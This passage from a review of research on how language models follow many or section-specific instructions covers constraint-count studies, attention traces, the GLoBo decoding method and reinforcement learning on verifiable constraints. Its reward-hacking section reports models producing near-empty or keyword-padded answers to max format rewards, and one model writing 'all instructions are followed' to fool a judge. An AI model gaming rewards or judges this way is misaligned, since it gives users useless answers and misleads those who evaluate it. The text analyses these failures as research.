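Another comparison makes the estimate for GPT-5 nano doubtful. At the highest density, a long outline has about 15 more constraints than a short one because it has more sections. The slope for long outlines predicts that 15 more constraints would lower GPT-5 nano's score by about nine points, yet it scores 0.47 on both. The long outlines may have easier topics, and their constrained sections have slightly fewer constraints each, which could offset some of the drop. But the slopes have no published error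 margins, and Claude Fable 5's slope changes from −3.5 to zero between short and long outlines. The general pattern, in which weaker models' scores fall more as constraints are added, is more reliable than any single figure.

The regression doesn't show whether later sections score lower than earlier ones, because Goldstein and colleagues don't break the scores down by position. Extra content requirements may also make the document longer, so length isn't entirely constant even here.

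### Up to twelve constraints on a short text

Vasileva's study, published in August 2026, gives clearer evidence on the effect of the number of constraints because the texts are short. When a prompt sets an exact word count, for instance, it is between 40 and 60. Each of the 4,527 prompts contains a topic and between one and twelve constraints. One typical prompt requires a short essay on renewable energy that avoids a certain letter, has three paragraphs and includes the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". A few constraints apply to each sentence or paragraph, but none applies to a named section of a long document.

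The 36 types of constraint fall into eight groups, from vocabulary and format to arithmetic and logic puzzles. Vasileva drew settings such as word counts from the same ranges however many constraints a prompt had, so that prompts with more constraints would not also have harder ones. The constraints in each prompt were in random order, and a constraint's position in the list had almost no effect on whether models met it.

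The study reports instruction-level and prompt-level accuracy, along with a "half-life" for each model. This is the smallest number of constraints at which the model fully satisfies fewer than half of its prompts. The middle columns below give instruction-level accuracy for six of the 15 models:

| Model | 1 constraint | 4 constraints | 8 constraints | 12 constraints | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
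| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 91% | 80% | 53% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79% | 84% | 66% | 37% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 60% | 30% | 18% | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 28% | 12% | 12% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62% | 52% | 43% | 37% | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48% | 17% | 15% | 12% | 1 |

GPT-5.5 met 98% of constraints when each prompt contained one, but only 80% when each contained eight. Document length can't explain this drop, so the number of instructions must itself matter.

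#### Is the decline abrupt?

Vasileva describes a "phase transition" in which success on whole prompts collapses while success on single constraints declines gradually. When prompts had eight constraints, the models met 41% of the constraints on average but met every constraint in only 5.7% of prompts. Some gap is inevitable because missing one constraint fails the whole prompt.

The study's own formula describes a smooth decline. For $k$ constraints, it gives

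$$\text{prompt-level accuracy} \approx e^{-0.376k} + 0.003$$

Each extra constraint multiplies the first term by $e^{-0.376}$, or about 0.69. The formula gives 69% for one constraint, 47% for two, 11% for six and 5% for eight. The largest drop in percentage points comes with the second constraint, and the curve has no threshold after which it suddenly falls.

Vasileva also concludes that models stop following instructions reliably beyond five or six constraints, but this description fits only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Twelve of the 15 models have a half-life of three or less.

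#### Do the constraints interfere with one another?

Vasileva attributes the decline to accumulation rather than interference, because failures on different constraints are almost uncorrelated. The average correlation between pairs of constraints is 0.067, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The strongest correlations have a mechanical cause. For example, a response with the wrong number of sentences fails both the sentence-count constraint and any constraint requiring the first letters of its sentences to spell a word.

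This rules out particular pairs of clashing constraints as the source of most of the damage. More general interference is still possible, because the other constraints must have some effect for GPT-5.5's accuracy on individual constraints to fall from 98% to 80%.

Failures also cluster more than the small correlations suggest. If the average model met each of eight constraints independently 41% of the time, it would meet all eight in fewer than one prompt in a thousand, but the actual rate is 5.7%. Part of this difference comes from averaging strong and weak models together, but GPT-5.5 on its own also does somewhat better than it would if its failures were independent.

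#### Output limits, formatting and refusals

Some of the low scores have more to do with the output limit than with tracking constraints. Most models were limited to 4,096 tokens, including their reasoning, and may need more reasoning as constraints are added. DeepSeek V4 Pro's half-life rose from three to five in a later test with a larger limit. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from tenth place to second when its limit went from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens. In these cases, the effect of adding instructions is again hard to separate from the effect of output length, even though the finished texts are short.

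The models also had to put their answer between two markers, which Gemini 3.1 Pro did only 47% of the time. When the markers were missing, the checker tested the whole response, including any reasoning, so many constraints could fail at once. About half of GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on satisfiable prompts were refusals.

#### Planning and retrying

Vasileva tested three remedies, each on three models. Asking the model to plan before writing did not consistently help. Planning seemed to help in CogWriter, but its plan assigned instructions to particular floors or weeks, and a short text has no such parts.

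Asking the model to check and revise its answer, or taking the best of five attempts, extended the half-life by one or two constraints. Taking the best of five raised prompt-level accuracy by at most 22 to 24 points, but would have raised it by 51 to 54 if the attempts had been independent. Models tend to fail the same prompt repeatedly, which probably also limits the benefit of asking again for sections of a document that failed.

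### Attention to the prompt

A language model produces text one token at a time. For each new token, its *attention heads* assign weights to all the earlier tokens, in the prompt and in the text so far. Each head's weights add up to 1 and determine how strongly each earlier token contributes to that head's output.

He, Yang and colleagues wanted to know how much weight goes to the instructions as a document grows. They marked the set $C$ of prompt tokens that express constraints. For each new token at step $t$, they averaged the weights on those tokens over all $N$ heads and $L$ layers of the model:

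$$\bar{\alpha}^{(t)} = \frac{1}{L\,N\,|C|} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{j \in C} A_{n,j}^{(l,t)}$$

Here $A_{n,j}^{(l,t)}$ is the weight that head $n$ in layer $l$ puts on prompt token $j$. Plotting this average for every token gives an *attention trace*. The traces come from two small models, each asked for 40 sections, and have a peak wherever a new section begins:

- Qwen2.5 3B has regular peaks for the first 1,500 tokens. Attention then drops almost to zero and the model repeats itself.
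- Qwen2.5 7B has regular peaks until about token 750, where there is an unusually large one. The model then skips the middle sections and jumps to the last.
- In another run, Qwen2.5 7B's peaks shrink from one section to the next, and it stops after three sections and 313 tokens.

A simple loss of attention doesn't explain the second trace, because attention to the constraints rose just before the failure. He, Yang and colleagues call this pattern "attention instability" and treat it as a separate type of failure. With so few traces, though, it is easy to find something unusual near a failure after the fact. The researchers don't report how often large or shrinking peaks occur in documents that turn out well.

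Attention to the prompt should also decline somewhat in a run where nothing goes wrong. Because attention weights add up to 1, each token tends to get a smaller share as the text grows. If a model spread its attention evenly, each token of a 100-token prompt would get 1/400 of it after 300 tokens of output and 1/6,100 after 6,000. Comparing the traces with this kind of baseline would make them more informative.

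The traces show only a correlation, and causation could run the other way. A model stuck in a loop probably attends to the phrases it is repeating, so the loop could cause the low attention to the prompt. Starting a new section could likewise cause the peaks, since the model then has to work out which section comes next. He, Yang and colleagues describe the traces as "diagnostic, correlational evidence rather than a complete causal proof", and mention other possible causes, such as a shortage of long texts in the training data. In an appendix, however, they link the "root cause" of early stopping to the decline in attention.

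A more basic problem is that the traces can't show whether a model stops attending to the instruction for day 30 before it writes day 30. They come from a diary task that seems to have required only a number of entries and a minimum length. The prompt for the simple diary sets no first letters, keywords or themes for particular days.

A stronger test would change the models' attention directly and measure whether compliance improves. Vasileva summarises one such experiment, *Attend to the Active* (Lv, Qin and colleagues, 2026). Accuracy fell from 60% to 48% as prompts gained subtasks, and the models spread their attention over all the subtasks, including those not currently relevant. Steering attention during writing, with no further training, recovered six to ten points. This is better evidence that attention matters, and it connects attention to the number of instructions rather than to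 length.

### GLoBo: forcing the next heading

He, Yang and colleagues use the traces to motivate GLoBo, a method that changes how a model selects its next token and needs no training. Before each selection, the model gives every possible token $j$ a score $s_j$, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. GLoBo adjusts these scores:

$$s'_j = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } j \text{ would end the document too early or is on the banned list} \\ s_j + \beta & \text{if } j \text{ belongs to the next heading and the section is due to end} \\ s_j & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

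A score of $-\infty$ makes a token impossible. Adding $\beta$ makes the next heading more likely, and a bonus of 3, for example, multiplies its odds by about 20. For each section, the method works like this:

1. The model writes normally until the section reaches its target length.
2. GLoBo waits for a full stop or a line break, then raises the scores for the next heading.
3. If no such break comes within a set margin, for instance 100 tokens, GLoBo raises the scores anyway.
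4. Until the last section, the model can't produce the token that ends the document.

The banned list is meant to prevent closing remarks such as "I hope these sections are helpful". Taken literally, the formula would ban the words "I" and "hope" everywhere, which would make a diary awkward to write and a constraint requiring the keyword "hope" impossible to satisfy. The software presumably matches whole phrases instead.

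These are the average numbers of sections that Qwen2.5 7B wrote, with and without GLoBo:

| Sections requested | Unmodified | With GLoBo |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 15 |
| 50 | 43 | 45 |
| 100 | 10 | 88 |
| 200 | 8 | 147 |
| 500 | 3 | 327 |

The 15 out of 20 is probably a copying error, because that average, its standard deviation and the length accuracy beside it are all identical to LongWriter 8B's. GLoBo raised the number of sections written from 10 to 88 out of 100, while four other ways of adjusting token selection, including a repetition penalty and a length constraint, reached only 22 to 28. It is unclear why 12 sections are still missing, since GLoBo should prevent the model from ending the document before the last section. Some runs may have reached a limit on output length.

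GLoBo acts on headings and endings, not on attention, but the modified model's trace still has a sharp peak at the start of each of the 40 sections, across nearly 6,000 tokens. A long output evidently doesn't prevent the model from attending to the prompt. The result also fits the idea that starting a section causes the peak, rather than the peak causing the model to start a section.

He, Yang and colleagues offer a second explanation for GLoBo's success, that it reduces drift in the model's internal state, but this drift appears too late to explain why the unmodified model usually stops after about 445 words, or roughly 670 tokens. They measure drift as the cosine similarity between the current state and the state at token 100, where 1 means that the two point in the same direction. At 1,000 tokens, the similarity is slightly higher for the unmodified model than with GLoBo (0.87 against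 0.84). At 5,000 tokens, it is much lower (0.30 against 0.69), but unmodified runs that lasted for thousands of tokens were unusual, and the model was probably repeating itself in them.

#### The advertised gains

According to the abstract, GLoBo increases the base model's average output length by 148% and reduces its volatility by 69%. The base model is Qwen2.5 7B, but both figures are actually comparisons with LongWriter 8B:

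| 100-section story | Average length | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 445 words | 17.0% |
| LongWriter 8B | 6,320 words | 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B with GLoBo | 15,651 words | 14.0% |

GLoBo's output is 148% longer than LongWriter's and about 35 times as long as the base model's. Its coefficient of variation is 69% lower than LongWriter's but only about 18% lower than the base model's. The abstract therefore greatly understates the gain in length over the base model and overstates the gain in stability.

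#### Runs without randomness

The runs in which the model always picked the most probable token, a method called *greedy decoding*, seemed to rule out randomness as the cause of early stopping. He, Yang and colleagues also fixed the random seed in these runs. These are the averages next to those from the normal runs:

| Request | Normal runs | Greedy runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 sections, unmodified | 43.3 sections, 1,367 words | 14.2 sections, 612 words |
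| 50 sections, GLoBo | 45.0 sections, 8,056 words | 46.5 sections, 8,431 words |
| 100 sections, unmodified | 10.3 sections, 445 words | 10.3 sections, 445 words |
| 100 sections, GLoBo | 88.0 sections, 15,651 words | 88.0 sections, 15,651 words |

For 100 sections, the greedy results (generated without randomness) are identical to the normal ones down to the word, both with and without GLoBo. That is very unlikely to happen by chance, so the greedy results are probably copies. For 50 sections, the results differ, and the unmodified model did much worse with greedy decoding.

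In a separate test, He, Yang and colleagues requested 50 sections from Qwen2.5 7B at three levels of randomness. Even at the lowest level, the model stopped at about 1,300 words, far short of the 10,000-word target. More randomness led to more runs with endless repetition, but the average length stayed far below the target. Randomness therefore doesn't seem to cause the short outputs, although the model oddly wrote twice as much with very little randomness as with none.

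#### Localised instructions under GLoBo

He, Yang and colleagues don't report how often the model meets the first-letter, keyword and theme constraints when it uses GLoBo. The closest result is from three people who rated 100 long outputs without knowing which model wrote them. They gave GLoBo 8.4 out of 10 for following instructions, compared with 5.2 for the unmodified model. These ratings apply to whole documents, so they could simply reflect the larger number of sections.

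Running the constrained tasks with GLoBo would help show whether the low scores come from missing sections or disobeyed instructions. In a 100-section document with 20 constrained sections, the unmodified model would write about two of the 20 if it stopped as early as it did on the plain story. With GLoBo, it would write about 18. If most of those 18 met their constraints, early stopping would be the main cause of the low scores. If few did, the model would be failing to follow instructions even in sections it wrote, and forcing the headings would not be enough.

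## Training a model on section-level scores

GLoBo forces an already trained model to write headings. The alternative is to train the model to do better, using any test that software can score. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score is called the *reward*.

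Goldstein and colleagues built a training set, LIFT-Train, with the software that generates LIFT-Bench. They used the benchmark's scoring formula, unchanged, as the reward. LIFT-Train has 34,258 tasks. The software turned 3,681 short outlines and 2,978 long ones into four tasks each, one for each density level, and added 7,622 flat tasks. No topic appears in both the training set and the benchmark.

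They trained with GRPO, a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024) in which the model writes several responses to the same prompt and a program scores them all. Training then makes the responses that beat the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. If response $i$ earns the reward $r_i$, the size and direction of the adjustment depend on its *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

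If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. This would often happen in a document with many constraints if only perfect responses earned a reward. A model that has an independent 90% chance of meeting each of 30 constraints writes a perfect response 4% of the time, so about 70% of groups of eight would have no perfect response. LIFT-Train avoids this by giving partial credit.

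The stricter reward may work better on prompts with fewer requirements. He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick on lists of criteria marked by a judge in *AdvancedIF*. The model scored 58.1% on their benchmark when only perfect responses earned a reward, and 53.6% when it was trained with partial credit. But the benchmark gives no partial credit either, which favours the stricter reward.

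### Two training sets compared

For comparison, Goldstein and colleagues trained the same model on IFTrain, which Pyatkin and colleagues released alongside IFBench. IFTrain has 29 types of verifiable constraint, all different from IFBench's, and checks them against the whole response. These are the results for Qwen2.5 7B after 180 training steps:

| Benchmark | Before training | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train | Change with IFTrain (points) | Change with LIFT-Train (points) |
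|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.712 | 0.764 | 0.723 | +5.2 | +1.1 |
| IFBench | 0.270 | 0.430 | 0.278 | +16.0 | +0.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 0.423 | 0.451 | 0.822 | +2.8 | +39.9 |
| AdvancedIF | 0.392 | 0.374 | 0.401 | −1.8 | +0.9 |
| ComplexBench | 0.324 | 0.316 | 0.327 | −0.8 | +0.3 |

Each training set mainly improved scores on the benchmark that most resembles it. Training on LIFT-Train hardly changed the model's scores on IFEval or IFBench, although both had plenty of room to improve.

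AdvancedIF and ComplexBench resemble neither training set. People wrote their prompts, and their requirements cover content as well as form. Goldstein and colleagues conclude that IFTrain makes the model worse on these benchmarks and LIFT-Train makes it slightly better, but they give no margins of error. AdvancedIF has 1,645 prompts, and a response passes only if it meets every criterion. At a score near 39%, the choice of prompts alone gives a margin of error of about 2.4 points either way, so both changes could be due to chance.

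Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) found more evidence that training on verifiable constraints alone doesn't reliably help with broader instructions, and often hurts. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, they trained five model set-ups on a mixture of IFTrain and IFEval constraints. On the single-request part of AdvancedIF, the pass rate fell in three set-ups and rose in two. Across AdvancedIF, ComplexBench and a third benchmark, training improved only 14 of 45 results.

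### Reward hacking

A model is *reward hacking* when it earns a high reward without doing what the reward is meant to encourage. In the IFTrain run, a response earned 1 if it met every constraint and 1/256 otherwise, whether or not it answered the request. Goldstein and colleagues checked 200 responses every ten steps. The median length fell from 114 words to 28.5 by step 180 and to 18 by step 390, while the reward rose to its maximum. By step 390, 38% of the responses had fewer than 30 words and still scored at least 0.8.

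One prompt asked how many solutions an equation has and required quotation marks nested three levels deep. The model wrote a long string of numbers in nested quotation marks, going up to 427. It never solved the equation but received the full reward.

Short answers score higher because every extra sentence is another chance to break a rule. For example, a limit of four uses per word is easier to meet in a few words than in a chapter. GRPO then makes the short response more likely because it scored higher than the longer responses to the same prompt. When a prompt sets a minimum length, the same pressure can lead the model to pad its answer instead. Pyatkin and colleagues give an example in which a model had to work out the best price for a flower shop in at least 972 words, using certain keywords, and repeated the keywords in bold over and over.

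Shorter answers aren't necessarily worse, since a maths problem may need only a few words. Yoon and colleagues measured quality directly by having GPT-5.6 Sol rate each response from 1 to 10 as an answer to the request. After training, average accuracy on IFBench's constraints rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while average quality fell from 4.5 to 3.0. Quality also fell by 1.3 points on prompts where the model had met the constraints both before and after training, so obeying awkward constraints doesn't fully explain the loss. Their reward gave partial credit, so a model can hack the reward without the all-or-nothing rule in Goldstein and colleagues' run.

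The same pattern appears in released models. Yoon and colleagues compared three OLMo 3 models before and after their last stage of training, which included verifiable constraints among other tasks. All three got better at meeting constraints and worse at answering.

### Why content requirements help

The model trained on LIFT-Train showed no such decline. Its median response length stayed between 389 and 534 words, and no response under 30 words scored 0.8 or higher.

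Goldstein and colleagues credit the content requirements in the reward, writing that a response that meets every formatting constraint but contains no real document scores close to zero. Their formula doesn't support this, because keywords, languages and emoji belong to the part of the score that carries 90% of the weight. Suppose a model copies the ice hockey outline, then writes "Puck puck puck" under Rules, an emoji under Equipment and one sentence of Spanish under History. The response meets three of the five constraints and scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64.

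The reward can still prevent hacking, because GRPO compares responses with one another. A response that also explains the offside rule scores 0.82 and beats the empty one. Under IFTrain's reward, the empty response would already get the full score, so adding an explanation could only lower it.

LIFT-Train differs from IFTrain in both scope and content, so its localised constraints might have prevented the reward hacking. To check this, Goldstein and colleagues trained a model on LIFT-Train's flat tasks alone, which have no sections but do include content requirements in their rewards. The responses did not get shorter, so localised constraints aren't necessary to prevent this kind of hacking.

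However, the control doesn't prove that content requirements were the cause, because LIFT-Train's flat tasks still ask for a document on an encyclopedia topic, whereas IFTrain's requests include maths problems. Training on the same flat tasks with the judged constraints removed from the reward would show whether content requirements were the cause.

*VerIF* (2025) also suggests that the judged part of a reward matters. Removing the judge from a mixed reward lowered a model's score on CFBench, a test with judged checklists, from 72% to 59%. Removing the code checks instead gave a score of 73%.

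Developers can also add a separate check on quality. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) describes a reward that requires the response to fulfil the intent of the request. Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model that rates the whole answer. Training on constraints alone had raised the IFBench score from 25.5% to 44.6% but lowered the score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, from 33.5 to 21.3. With the reward model added, AlpacaEval recovered to 31.6, but IFBench fell to 30%, losing about three quarters of its gain. Some of the IFBench improvement from training on constraints alone may therefore come from answers that neglect the request.

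### Training on one scope and testing on the other

The first comparison seems to show that global and localised instructions are separate skills, but IFBench and LIFT-Bench also use very different constraints. A model that has learned to write Spanish under one heading has had no practice in using only words of prime length. Goldstein and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3 32B are a better test, because all the tasks come from the same software and use the same types of constraint:

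| Training tasks | Score on flat tasks | Score on outlined tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.604 | 0.691 |
| Outlined only | 0.805 | – |
| Flat only | – | 0.798 |
| Both | 0.896 | 0.919 |

(The missing scores appear only in a chart.) Training only on outlined tasks produced 69% of the improvement on flat tasks that training on both kinds did. Training only on flat tasks produced 47% of the improvement on outlined tasks that training on both did. The mixtures were the same size, so the extra benefit of using both doesn't come from more data. Presenting the tasks from easy to hard made no difference.

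Much of what the model learned therefore applies to both localised and global instructions. The near-total lack of transfer between IFTrain and LIFT-Bench is probably due more to differences in the kinds of constraint than to differences in scope. Training on localised instructions also seems to help with global ones more than the reverse, but the evidence comes from only a few runs with no published margins of error.

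The result also helps explain why leading models did so badly on LIFT-Bench's flat tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 on them, while a much smaller model scored 0.805 after training on outlined tasks alone and 0.896 after training on both kinds. If the judge's verdicts are right, at most about a tenth of the flat constraints can be impossible to meet, so much of the difficulty must come from model behavior that training can change.

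### What the 40-point gain measures

Qwen2.5 7B, a small model from 2024, averaged 0.82 on LIFT-Bench after training. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 score 0.83 on a plain average of the ten splits, and GLM-5.3 scores 0.81. Qwen3 32B, trained on both kinds of task, reached an overall score of about 0.91 on the benchmark, roughly the same as Kimi K3, the best of the 17 models in the main evaluation.

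The small model is still worse at following instructions than Claude Opus 5. It passes only 40% of AdvancedIF, where the much older Claude 4 Sonnet passed 64% in tests by He and colleagues. Its training repeated LIFT-Bench's format thousands of times, with the same prompt template, types of constraint and rule about copying headings. Learning the heading rule alone could account for many points, because one changed heading can make a whole section fail.

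The model may also have learned to write texts that the judge scores highly, whether or not they follow the instructions. The reward and the benchmark use the same scoring method, and the benchmark's judge accepts many invalid texts. He et al. saw a model exploit a judge during training by adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses. They stopped this with a specially trained judge and two extra criteria, one of which penalises such remarks. Goldstein et al. don't report ratings of the trained model's documents by people or by a different judge.

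Even if the gain comes from familiarity with the format, it would help someone who needs documents in this format. But it doesn't show how well the model would follow localised instructions in another format, and the trained models have no published scores on IFHierBench or LongGenBench.

### One reward for the whole document

LIFT-Train checks each section separately but combines the results into a single reward, and GRPO gives every token the same advantage. If a model writes an excellent Rules section but fails the other two, the whole response may fall below the group's average, in which case training makes the good section less likely too. Over many responses such errors tend to cancel out, and the size of the gain shows that one reward is enough for documents of about 500 words. In a document with 100 sections, each section would contribute only about 1% of the reward, so its effect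 would be much harder to detect.

*Breaking the Long Horizon* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each part of a report its own reward. The model writes eight candidates for each part, all continuing the same earlier text. A judge scores them on how well they fit the section's title and outline, follow from the earlier text and address the request. GRPO then compares only those eight candidates with each other. This raised Qwen3 32B's overall score for long reports from 35.85 to 38.84, and beat training with a single reward per document. The reports had no keyword, language or similar constraints on particular sections, so the method's effect on following such instructions is unknown.

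Separate rewards can also miss faults that no single section causes, such as a report that exceeds its total word limit. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Academic Writing Workflows for Introduction Generation via Struct-Aware Policy Learning*, combine the two approaches. Their model writes a paper's introduction in one pass, with markers around each part, and the advantage for a token in part $k$ is

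$$A_k = \lambda A_{\text{whole}} + (1-\lambda)A_{\text{part }k}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the quality of the whole text counts. With LIFT-Bench's checks as the rewards for each part, a good Rules section could become more likely even when the rest of the document failed.
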